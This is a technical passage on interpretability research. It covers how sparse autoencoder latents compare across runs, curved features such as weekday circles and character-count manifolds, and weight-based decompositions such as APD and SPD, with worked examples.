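Most of these figures count two latents as the same if their directions are close. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) compares three measures of similarity. Decoder similarity is the cosine between the two latents' directions. Activation similarity, $\rho$, measures the extent to which they fire on the same inputs. Causal similarity measures whether removing each latent's contribution changes the model's output in the same way.

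Decoder similarity and activation similarity can disagree completely. If a latent splits into two that keep its direction but fire on different inputs, the two have a decoder similarity of 1 and an activation similarity of 0. Two latents with perpendicular directions that always fire together, with proportional strengths, have a decoder similarity of 0 and an activation similarity of 1.

Causal similarity takes a simple form if we treat the rest of the network as linear, with a matrix $J$ that turns a change in the activations into a change in the output:

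$$s_{\text{causal}}(j,k) = \rho(j,k)\,\cos(J d_j,\, J d_k).$$

The matrix can turn perpendicular directions into parallel ones, so latents that look unrelated may have the same effect. It can also remove what two similar directions share and leave only their difference. Of the three measures, only this one depends on the later layers, so it is the most relevant to whether two latents correspond to the same unit of computation. However, the experiments by Suvorikova and colleagues mainly use activation similarity.

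They replace the yes-or-no match with a graded one. Each latent has an energy, the average of its squared activation, and their method assigns the energy of one dictionary's latents to those of another, choosing the overall assignment that best pairs latents that fire together. In two SAEs for a tiny model trained on children's stories, one latent from each responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". About 99 per cent of the first latent's energy went to the second, but this accounted for only 55 per cent of the second's energy. The first latent therefore corresponds to roughly half of the second, although a reader would give both the same name based on their top words.

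In tests on three larger models, the weakest latents together held about 10 per cent of the energy but accounted for 28 to 40 per cent of the disagreement between seeds. This fits the finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that unstable latents fire less often and matter less.

### Keeping coarse and fine latents

Even if every run agreed, a researcher would still have to choose a dictionary size. A small dictionary may lack "make sure", while a large one may have broken up "Germany". Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to keep both levels in one dictionary. The main loss of a Matryoshka SAE adds up the errors of its nested reconstructions:

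$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{i} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{m_i} \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\hat{x}_{m_i}$ uses only the first $m_i$ latents. For Gemma-2-2B, the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

A latent has the same activation in every reconstruction that includes it. If a general latent among the first 2,048 were inactive whenever a specific latent near the end of the list was active, the first four reconstructions would be less accurate, though the last might not be.

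We can estimate the effect using the earlier example of "starts with S" and "short". Suppose the first reconstruction has only the general latent, the second has both, and an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$ applies to each. If the "short" latent takes over a share $\delta$ of the S direction, the loss on "short" is

$$1 + \delta^2 + \lambda\left(2 - 2\delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right),$$

which is lowest at $\delta \approx 0.1$. Under the standard loss, the best value was 1. Nesting therefore greatly reduces absorption in this case without quite eliminating it.

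Bussmann and colleagues saw much the same in trained models. On a small model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept the general latent and also had latents for individual names. On Gemma-2-2B, with 40 active latents, a Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. It explained slightly less of the variance, 70 per cent rather than 72, and took about 50 per cent longer to train.

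At the largest size tested, meta-SAEs trained on the two kinds of dictionary explained 42 per cent of the variance in the Matryoshka directions and 55 per cent in the BatchTopK ones. The Matryoshka latents therefore seem to share fewer parts, but many could still be compounds.

When more latents were active, the language model predicted text about equally well from either SAE's reconstructions, although the Matryoshka reconstructions were less accurate. Bussmann and colleagues took this as a sign that the Matryoshka latents might capture the model's own representations better. The result does suggest that the extra errors fall in directions that have little effect on the model's predictions. But the model receives only the sum of the active latents, so this test can't distinguish a single "Einstein" latent from several latents that add up to the same vector.

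The hierarchy also depends on the nested sizes, which the researchers choose. The early latents must be useful on many inputs, so they tend to represent common patterns, whether or not the network treats those patterns as general categories. On a network trained to play chess, Matryoshka SAEs recovered known features of the board about as well as other designs when few latents were active, and slightly worse when many were.

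In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) report that Matryoshka dictionaries still vary between runs, and they try to extract a reusable core. They trained an SAE on Gemma-2-2B and estimated how much each latent in the smallest nested dictionary affected the model's predictions. They kept the smallest set of latents that accounted for 90 per cent of the total estimated effect and copied its encoder directions, frozen, into a new SAE whose other weights were trained from scratch. After seven rounds, 197 of about 65,000 latents had been selected in both of the last two rounds.

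Unlike the standard SAE loss, this selection depends on what later layers do with the activations. But each round took its core directions from the previous one, so the survival of the 197 latents is weaker evidence than if each round had found them independently. A stronger test would be to run the whole procedure from several seeds and compare the resulting cores.

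## Days of the week and line lengths: when the unit is a curve

A Matryoshka SAE can keep general latents alongside specific ones, but each latent is still a single direction. Some variables don't fit along one direction. The days of the week, for example, form a loop, and no arrangement along a straight line keeps every day next to both of its neighbours. If a network stores the days as points on a circle and its later layers use the position on that circle, then the latents for "Monday" and "Tuesday" are parts of a larger unit, even though they are easy to name.

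In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) define when a variable needs more than one dimension. They treat a feature, here meaning an intermediate variable, as a function that maps some of the inputs to points in a space of a few dimensions. A feature is *reducible* if some rotation and shift of that space splits the feature into parts $a$ and $b$ that meet one of two conditions. Either the parts are statistically independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$, or the feature is a mixture of two kinds of point that never overlap, one of which needs fewer dimensions.

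Colour and shape together form a reducible feature if they occur independently. Dog breeds also form a reducible feature if each breed has its own direction, because only one breed occurs at a time. Points spread around a circle form an *irreducible* feature, because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, however we rotate the axes, and no straight line passes through more than two of the points.

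Engels and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is purely statistical and involves no interventions. It is also easier to satisfy than it looks, because seven unrelated features that never occur together would pass the same test if superposition placed them at the corners of a heptagon in one plane. Evidence that weekdays form a real loop has to come from the order of the days, from what lies between them and from interventions.

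### Finding the circles

Engels and colleagues found their circles with SAEs. A large enough SAE tends to cover a circle with many latents, each pointing in nearly the same direction as its neighbours, so they looked for clusters of latents with similar directions. They sorted about 25,000 latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 Small into 1,000 clusters and reconstructed the activations from one cluster at a time. The reconstructions from one cluster showed the days of the week in order around a circle, those from another showed the months, and those from a third showed the years of the twentieth century. These clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a score for irreducibility.

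The same approach found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B, a larger open model, with "weekend" lying between Saturday and Sunday. In one of that model's last layers, "very late on Monday" fell on the Tuesday side of Monday, and "very early on Monday" on the Sunday side. If the days were seven unrelated features, we would not expect this order or these intermediate points. But Engels and colleagues inspected about 2,000 clusters in Mistral 7B and found no other obvious cases, and they could not tell whether such features are rare or their method misses most of them.

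### Two days after Saturday

Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and place day $\alpha$ at the point

$$c(\alpha) = \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right).$$

Moving forward by two days is then a rotation by two sevenths of a turn, or about 103 degrees. Saturday is day 5, so

$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.22 & -0.97 \\ 0.97 & -0.22 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} -0.22 \\ -0.97 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

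which is Monday. The same matrix works for every starting day, and it takes a point midway between Saturday and Sunday to one midway between Monday and Tuesday.

With seven separate weekday latents, adding two days requires a list of seven replacements, such as Saturday to Monday and Sunday to Tuesday. Covering durations of one to seven days takes 49 entries, which give the right answers but are independent of one another.

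The two descriptions also make different predictions about switching on "Monday" and "Thursday" together. If the latents were independent variables, the model should treat both days as present. On the circle, the two vectors nearly cancel, and their sum has a length of 0.45 and points between Tuesday and Wednesday.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday sums correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. Mistral answered 125 of the 144 month sums correctly and Llama answered 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but failed both tasks, so having them is not enough to do the arithmetic.

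The researchers then fitted a linear map from the five main directions of variation in the activations to the circle. For a prompt about one day, they substituted another day's point on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations with those from a prompt about the other day. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the model's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

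These interventions show that position in the plane encodes the starting day, but not that the model rotates anything. The researchers recorded only the highest-scoring day at each point, and seven separate detectors, each measuring position along one day's direction, would also divide the plane into sectors by angle.

Other results from the same work give some support to circular arithmetic. When the duration varies between prompts, the network has to combine two angles $a$ and $b$, and $\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$ requires products. Each product contains two circles at once, because

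$$\cos a \cos b = \tfrac12\cos(a+b) + \tfrac12\cos(a-b).$$

An imperfect calculation could therefore leave traces of the difference $a-b$, which is useless for the task. Engels and colleagues fitted the activations at the position of the answer with a sum of simple functions and found a trace of it. In layer 21 of Mistral 7B, separate terms for the day and the duration explained 91.4 per cent of the variance. Adding a circle for the answer raised this to 94.4 per cent, and adding a circle for the day minus the duration raised it to 96.3 per cent. But several nearby layers also needed a special term for sums with a duration of one day, so part of the calculation may be a lookup.

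The wrong answers suggest that the two models differ. Of Mistral 7B's 18 errors, 13 were one day too early. This could happen if the rotation fell short, but also if a lookup confused neighbouring days. Llama 3 8B answered "Tuesday" or "Thursday" in 18 of its 20 errors, whatever the sum. For example, it answered "Tuesday" for two days after Saturday, where Mistral 7B correctly answered "Monday".

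In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through Llama 3.1 8B's average activations for each answer, a day of the week. They then moved the activations from one day to another, either along the curve or in a straight line. The most likely answer changed one day at a time along the curve, but jumped between non-adjacent days along the line. The straight line also took the model's outputs almost three times as far from those it produces naturally. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar advantage for following the curve when steering a model towards a chosen distribution.

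Wurgaft and colleagues propose that positions along such curves are the right units for causal analysis. Their experiment is good evidence against a single straight direction for the weekday, but weaker evidence against seven latents. The fitted curve passes through the average for every day along the way, so moving from one average to the next would also produce ordered answers. The experiment also used tasks in which the variable is the answer itself, and the researchers left controlling intermediate variables to future work.

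### Counting the characters in a line

The case for treating a curve as the unit is stronger when we know the weights that read it. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed maximum line width. The model receives text as tokens, without character counts. It has to work out how many characters the current line contains, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and judge whether the next word will fit.

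The researchers began with a dictionary of 10 million latents from a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. Ten of these latents responded to the number of characters so far in the line. On one word, for example, two latents were active, one covering roughly 35 to 55 characters and the other 45 to 65. The ranges overlapped, and they were wider at higher counts. A person looking at these ten latents would conclude that the model sorts positions into ten rough bins.

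Gurnee and colleagues looked for a simpler description by averaging the activations at each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variance. The ten latents lay at intervals along the curve, and the reconstruction from them followed it closely, with slight kinks near each latent.

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why the model would store the count along a curve rather than a single direction, even though a linear probe could predict it with an $R^2$ of 0.985. First, keeping 150 counts distinguishable along one line would require either very large activations or very small steps, while a curve can keep neighbouring counts apart without making the vectors much longer. Second, a curve lets the model compare two quantities by rotating one of them.

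### How an attention head turns the curve

Certain attention heads make the comparison. A head multiplies the activations at the current word by one matrix and those at earlier positions by another, and the inner product of the results determines how much attention each earlier position receives. The activations at the current word represent the character count $i$, and those at the preceding line breaks represent the line width $k$ on a similar curve.

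Suppose for simplicity that both curves are circles, with each count or width at an angle of $\omega$ times its value. If the head turns the count forward by $\varepsilon$ characters, the inner product is

$$\cos\big(\omega\,(k - i - \varepsilon)\big).$$

Within the range covered by one turn, this is highest when $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the line width. With one-dimensional codes, the head could only multiply the character count by the line width. The product is 2,250 when a 50-character line has 5 characters left and 2,300 when a 100-character line has 77 left, so it can't be used to tell when the end is near.

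Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for every character count and every line width, passed the probes' directions through one attention head's matrices, and found that each count lined up with a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer did not produce this alignment. A linear map can slide only some curves along themselves, so its success here suggests that the shape of the whole curve matters to the computation.

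One attention head isn't precise enough to determine how many characters remain on the line. The first head examined gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters, but other heads use different offsets, and the sum of the heads' outputs separates all the relevant values. A later layer represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word at nearly right angles, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

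Interventions confirmed that the model uses the six-dimensional space. Deleting it substantially harmed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In another test, the last line had 42 characters, the limit was 50, and the next word, "aluminum.", needed ten more characters. The researchers could switch the predicted line break on and off by replacing the average activations for 42 characters with those for other counts, even when they changed only the six dimensions.

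They also used their account of the heads to induce errors in the model's predictions. Some of the counting heads normally attend to the previous line break, but they also attend to "@@", a marker in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" in ordinary prose disrupted the predicted line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had a moderate effect, and those that caused large disruptions were mostly code symbols and delimiters. This supports their account of the heads, but it would support it equally if we described the count with latents.

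### Is a list of latents just a longer description?

Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two accurate descriptions of the same thing. The head's action on the curve can also be written as a table of weights between count latents and width latents. With ten of each, the table would have 100 numbers in place of one offset. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra length a "complexity tax". On this view, the objection to latents is about simplicity rather than faithfulness, two concerns that Olah treats as separate.

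The researchers' own investigation is a good argument for using latents. They first studied the task with probes and interventions alone, and made little progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for. For example, they hadn't thought to separate the line width from the character count. They found the right variables by using the latents. Drawing a curve also requires a known quantity to order the activations by, which is available for characters in a line but not for most of what a language model represents.

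Three of the latents fired over the same range of about 20 to 45 characters, but one fired at every line width, another mostly on wide lines, and the third near the end of the line. The curve of averages doesn't show these differences because it averages all activations with the same character count.

The latents were also accurate as a group in the weekday case. Engels and colleagues repeated their intervention in Mistral 7B using the plane they had found by clustering latents from layer 8. In that layer, intervening on the plane shifted the model's preference between the old and new answers by 2.01, compared with 2.58 for a probe fitted directly to the task. When they applied both to layer 6, the plane still shifted the preference by 2.32, while the probe had almost no effect.

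But the names of individual latents can describe them poorly even when the group is accurate. Gurnee and colleagues at first saw dozens of latents that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and could tell them apart only after testing them on text with known line widths. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the study on openly available models and found similar latents, whose automatically generated labels often did not reflect their role in counting.

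The shorter description also allows more predictions. Someone who knew the offset could predict the last of the 100 weights, along with the head's behaviour at line widths nobody had tested, while someone who had only measured the other 99 weights would have no particular reason to expect any value for it. For the character count, where researchers have examined the weights that read it, the curve is therefore a better candidate for the unit of computation than any of the ten latents. The case for weekdays is less complete because nobody has identified the weights that would perform the rotation.

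### 500 latents and 100 directions

Both descriptions could be accurate and still divide the curve differently from the network. Chughtai and Bushnaq illustrate this with a curve in ten dimensions. An SAE covers it with 500 latents, each active on a tiny segment. The network uses 100 directions of its own, which divide most of the curve more coarsely than the SAE's latents but some crucial stretches more finely.

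Suppose the SAE divides the curve into 500 equal segments, one per latent, while the network uses 80 of its directions for one important tenth of the curve and 20 for the rest. Each latent then spans about one and a half of the network's segments in the important tenth, while each of the network's segments spans more than 22 latents elsewhere. Few if any of the latents match one of the network's directions, but the SAE still fits the curve very closely. If the curve were a circle, using just the nearest latent would leave an error of at most 0.004 per cent of the vector's squared length. That figure would be the same if the network used 50 directions or treated the curve as a whole.

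The network might not even use the curve. Chughtai and Bushnaq also imagine a network whose two inputs always fall on a complicated curve because of how the data were generated. Even if the network treats the inputs as independent, an analysis of its activations will still find the curve.

Engels and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a circle and found that the division can be arbitrary. With ten latents, different random seeds produced different directions but almost the same sparsity loss. The character-counting latents were more consistent, and dictionaries of different sizes divided the counts into very similar ranges. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this is because a line, unlike a circle, gives the latents a fixed starting point. As with latents that recur between training runs, this agreement doesn't show that the network uses the same division.

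### Curves and larger dictionaries

If a curve can absorb any number of latents, making a dictionary larger may not help it find new features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat the training of an SAE as a problem of dividing $N$ latents among features:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

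where $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ occurs and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on it when it receives $n_i$ latents. A feature that is simply on or off needs one latent, and further latents are wasted on it. If all features were like this, an SAE would learn the $N$ most common ones. With a curve, each extra latent can lower the loss a little more.

A circle shows where the gain comes from. Four latents can already reconstruct every point exactly, but most points need two of them. With $n$ evenly spaced latents of length 1, reconstructing each point exactly from the two nearest gives an average L1 penalty of $\tan(\pi/n)/(\pi/n)$, which falls towards 1 as $n$ grows. The last column of the table below compares this gain, at $\lambda = 0.1$, with the gain from using the same latents for separate on-off features.

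| Latents on the circle | Average L1 | How many times as common as each missing feature the circle must be for doubling to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.273 | 165 |
| 8 | 1.055 | 1,700 |
| 16 | 1.013 | 15,000 |

A plain circle therefore soon stops gaining latents unless it is extremely common. Surfaces with more dimensions can take up far more latents. Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on spheres with six to eight dimensions was still falling slowly at 10,000 latents.

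They then assumed that feature frequencies fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary. If it is smaller, that number grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as large finds about five times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature improved slowly, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

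Whether this happens in practice depends partly on whether features vary in strength. When Michaud and colleagues let the points vary in distance from the origin, the SAEs gained nothing from having more than about two latents per dimension. This may be because of the encoder. A ReLU latent without a bias fires on half of a circle. A negative bias can narrow that range, but then the range changes with the strength of the input. The weekday circle in GPT-2 varies in strength, so an SAE may not devote many surplus latents to it.

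Michaud and colleagues leave the question open for real SAEs. They found few very similar latents in public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, though a finely divided curve should produce many. In one SAE, they checked latents whose nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity above 0.97 and found that these neighbours never fired.

An SAE can spread a curve over many latents even when they aren't near-duplicates. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and examined how they represented days, years, colours and other continuous quantities. Ideally, a small fixed group of latents would span each curve, or each latent would cover its own stretch. The SAEs did something in between, spreading each curve over many partly redundant latents. Among the latents for years, some fired on years with a particular final digit,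 while others carried information about the decade. This may mean that the model stores digits and decades separately, in which case the curve of years combines the two.

Bhalla and colleagues compared ways of grouping latents to recover curves from such dictionaries, using the three most relevant latents for each of three known curves. Grouping by similarity of direction, as Engels and colleagues did to form their clusters, failed to separate the groups. Measures of which latents tend to fire together, or tend not to, worked better. When they applied one of these measures to a whole dictionary, they also found a curve that nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They still call such grouping a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the pattern.

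## A network that squares a number: finding the units in the weights

Gurnee and colleagues could treat the character count as a single curve because they had examined the weights that read it. Chughtai and Bushnaq argue that information of this kind is indispensable, because one layer's activations cannot show which directions the next layer reads. One of their examples is a small network that approximates $x^2$ with ten neurons. Three neurons are enough to show the problem:

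$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-2), \qquad y = h_1 + 2h_2 + 2h_3 .$$

| $x$ | Activations | $h_1 + 2h_2 + 2h_3$ | $h_1 - 2h_2 + 2h_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 9 | 1 |

The output equals $x^2$ at all four whole numbers and is at most a quarter too high between them. The next layer depends only on the activations' component along $(1, 2, 2)$, so adding 2 to $h_1$ and subtracting 1 from $h_2$ changes the activations but not the output.

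This direction does not stand out in the activations. If the four values of $x$ are equally common, the first neuron has a variance of 1.25, the second 0.69 and the third 0.19, although the output gives the first neuron the least weight. Principal component analysis finds a direction of about $(0.78, 0.57, 0.26)$, which accounts for 95 per cent of the variance but lies 36 degrees away from $(1, 2, 2)$. Projections onto it, scaled to give 1 at $x = 1$, are 2.7 at $x = 2$ and 4.8 at $x = 3$, while the correct squares are 4 and 9.

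An SAE could reconstruct these activations perfectly with three latents, one for each non-zero point, and never use more than one at a time. A researcher would accurately name them "one", "two" and "three". But none of them points along $(1, 2, 2)$. In terms of these latents, the next layer looks like a lookup table that maps "one" to 1, "two" to 4 and "three" to 9.

The last column of the table shows the output of a second network, which has the same three neurons but output weights of $(1, -2, 2)$. It outputs 1 when $x$ is odd and 0 when $x$ is even. Its activations are the same as those of the network that squares $x$, but the two networks' output weight vectors are almost at right angles.

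### A curve that the network ignores

Chughtai and Bushnaq give an example of a curve that a network does not use, and a simple version of it mirrors the squaring network. Suppose a network adds two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and $y$ happens to equal $x^2$ in all the available data. The activations then lie on a parabola, and someone who plotted them might conclude that the network had learned to square.

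A description in terms of positions along the parabola predicts every output correctly on the available data. It predicts nothing for an input such as $x = 2$, $y = 1$, which is not on the parabola, although the network returns 3 for it.

Chughtai and Bushnaq expect real networks to contain a lot of unused structure. Training data reflect more relationships in the world than a network of limited size can learn to use. The rest can survive in the activations, because activations are just transformed data. Fully understanding the activations could therefore be harder than understanding the network.

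Looking at two layers does not necessarily help. A reader of the post imagined a layer that only rotates the plane, leaving the curve intact. A method trained on both the layer's input and output would still cut the curve into segments and describe the rotation as a long list of input segments mapping to output segments. Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed, and had already noted that standard transcoders, which are sparse replacements for whole layers, have this weakness.

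### 80,000 functions in 40,000 neurons

The squaring network has only one row of output weights, so anyone who looks at them can see which direction matters. Chughtai and Bushnaq therefore describe a larger case. A layer of 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 functions of different inputs, and few of these inputs are present at once. Each function uses ten neurons, and the layer writes its results into a 10,000-dimensional space.

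Each neuron then helps compute 20 functions on average. Each function occupies a ten-dimensional part of the activation space, and these parts must overlap, because without overlap they would need 800,000 dimensions in total. The next layer might use only one direction in each part. The other nine would then be by-products of the calculation, like the directions perpendicular to $(1, 2, 2)$.

These leftover directions could look meaningful. Suppose one function's input is an oven temperature, which appears only in recipes. Its ten neurons respond when that input is present, so almost any mixture of them fires mainly on recipes. Some mixtures might fire only for hot ovens or only for cool ones. A researcher reading each mixture's top examples would find a sensible pattern, although the next layer ignores nine of every ten independent directions. Chughtai and Bushnaq expect such directions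 to make partial sense and to interact with the next layer in a very complicated way.

The numbers are hypothetical, and the post does not measure how common this is in trained networks. Some theoretical work supports the idea that layers contain many readable functions that nothing uses. Shi and colleagues describe a proof that a linear readout can recover the AND of every pair of inputs even from a suitable random layer, if the layer is wide enough.

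### Gradients and effects on the output

Several readers of the post thought the problem was solvable. One tried the squaring example and pointed out that the gradient of the output with respect to the activations immediately gives the right direction. This gradient is $(1, 2, 2)$ on every input in the three-neuron network. It would vary between inputs in a deeper network, but researchers could still analyse gradients and activations together.

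Another reader suggested training SAEs to preserve the model's output rather than the activations. This could work in the squaring network because the SAE wouldn't have to reproduce anything the next layer ignores, so a single latent along $(1, 2, 2)$ would be enough. Over the four inputs, that latent's activations add up to 4.67, compared with 6.98 for the latents "one", "two" and "three", so an L1 penalty would favour the single latent. A limit on the number of active latents would not favour either dictionary, because both use at most one latent at a time.

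The same reader argued that even if five or ten latents stood in for $x^2$, they would fire on the right inputs, and researchers could find the square further downstream. Chughtai and Bushnaq answered that working out the model's features from its later computations is the entire purpose of a decomposition. If finding the features requires those computations, one layer's activations are not enough. Chughtai and Bushnaq also doubted that existing methods of this kind handled all their examples.

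Chughtai and Bushnaq's answer holds for the claim as they define it, which concerns methods that explain each layer in isolation. That claim is narrower than their post's title suggests. One critic pointed this out, arguing that a layer's activations are a good place to start because they contain everything the model needs for its prediction. Chughtai and Bushnaq accepted that they had no conclusive argument.

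### Splitting the weights

A layer's weights determine which directions it reads, so another approach is to split the weights themselves into parts. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where Chughtai and Bushnaq wrote their post, was already working on this. But the weights alone don't show what each part represents. As one reader noted, a person could know every weight of a network that separates A from B without knowing what A and B are. The methods therefore run the network on data while splitting its weights.

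Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced *attribution-based parameter decomposition*, or APD. It treats all the network's weights as one long list and looks for components, each a list of the same length, with three properties:

- The components add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible to produce its output on any one input.
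- Each component is simple, which here means that its matrices have low rank and span few layers.

A rank-1 matrix has the form $u v^{\top}$. It reads the activations along one direction, $v$, and writes the result along one direction, $u$. Components must be simple, because otherwise the whole network could count as a single component that is sufficient for every input.

In each training step, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It keeps the components with the largest estimated effects, runs the network with only those, and adjusts them to reproduce the original output. Two penalties also push the components to sum to the original weights and to have low rank.

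Braun and colleagues call the resulting components mechanisms and suggest defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. This definition would exclude an arbitrary property such as "cat or car", unless the network has a mechanism dedicated to that combination.

APD takes a lot of computation because every component is as large as the network, and the researcher must also guess how many components an input needs. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed both problems with a method called SPD. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, and a small extra network predicts an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 for every piece on every input. Training multiplies each piece by a random number between $g$ and 1, requires the output to stay the same, and penalises high importances. The output must therefore stay the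 same however much a piece with $g = 0$ is scaled down, in any combination with other unimportant pieces.

We can apply these criteria to the output weights of the squaring network. If we treat the weights as a single piece, $(1, 2, 2)$, that piece is necessary whenever $x$ is 1, 2 or 3, an average of 0.75 pieces over the four inputs. Splitting them by neuron, into $(1,0,0)$, $(0,2,0)$ and $(0,0,2)$, raises the average to 1.5. The single piece is therefore better by these criteria, and it is also the direction the network uses to compute its output.

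But there is a rival:

$$(1, 2, 2) = (1, -2, 1) + (0, 4, -8) + (0, 0, 9).$$

The first piece contributes 1 only when $x = 1$, the second contributes only when $x = 2$, and the third only when $x = 3$. Together they form the table of squares in the weights. The table also needs 0.75 pieces on average, and removing the unimportant pieces in any combination does no harm. But if $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 3, the table needs 1.67 pieces on average, while the single piece needs 1, so the table is ruled out. The answer therefore still depends on the data, even though the method splits the weights.

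### Toy models with known mechanisms

Both teams began with the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, which passes a list of features through a layer with fewer units than features. Each column of the model's weight matrix matters only when the corresponding feature is present, so the columns are the natural choice of mechanisms. The table compares the recovered columns with the true ones.

| Toy model | Method | Average cosine with the true column | Length relative to the true column |
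|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.89 |
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 0.99 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.94 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 1.01 |

Bushnaq and colleagues then added an identity matrix, which passes activations on unchanged, to the middle of the model. This tests for feature splitting, because a sparse dictionary could describe the matrix with ever more latents, one for each kind of input, even though the matrix does the same thing every time. In the model with two hidden dimensions, SPD found two pieces for the identity matrix and five for the features, as expected, and left its remaining pieces with almost no weight. APD failed on this model.

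A harder test used a network that appears to compute more functions than it has neurons. It has 50 neurons and 100 inputs, few of them non-zero at once, and must return $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each input. Both methods split the neurons' input weight matrix into 100 parts, one per input. In the output weight matrix, APD found about 100 components, while SPD found 50 pieces that nearly always act together and so form a single component.

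Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right and APD had a badly chosen limit on active components. SPD did reproduce each neuron's contribution more closely. But it broke the second matrix into roughly one piece per input when they set the penalty on importance too high, and the toy model provided no ground truth for that matrix, so they had not known the right answer in advance.

### The compressed-computation dispute

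Later evidence raised doubts about whether the network was doing what its builders thought. Braun and colleagues had compared it with a simple strategy that gives one neuron to each of 50 inputs and ignores the other 50. The trained network had a lower error, which suggested that it was computing all 100 functions with shared neurons, or *computing in superposition*. The researchers called this "compressed computation" instead, because they suspected that the network's solution depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should.

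Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The network first places its 100 inputs along random directions in 1,000 dimensions and later reads them back along the same directions. A direct connection carries the inputs past the neurons. Because the random directions are not exactly at right angles, a little of each input leaks into the outputs for the others, and the neurons can reduce the error by cancelling the leaks. Their real task is therefore

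$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx ,$$

where the matrix $M$ describes the leakage.

Without $M$, the trained network no longer beat the simple strategy on sparse inputs. A network that had learned with $M$ lost its advantage as soon as Bhagat and colleagues continued its training without $M$. The advantage grew as the entries in $M$ got larger, until they reached a size of about 0.03. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about that size, so the original design happened to be close to the most favourable setting.

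The evidence is strong that the advantage depends on $M$, but $M$ does not fully explain the network. Bhagat and colleagues constructed a solution from $M$ alone, which beat the simple strategy but did not match the trained network. Shi and colleagues also note that the main curves come from single runs.

In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the direct connection, which also removed the leakage. With squared error, the network still learned half the functions and ignored the rest. When they used the fourth power of the error instead, it learned all 100 about equally well. Heimersheim was an author of all three studies.

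The choice of exponent can change which solution has the lower total error. Suppose a network can either make an error of 1 on one function and none on another, or an error of 0.75 on both. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 1.13 in the second, so ignoring one function is better. With fourth powers, the totals are 1 and 0.63, so sharing is better.

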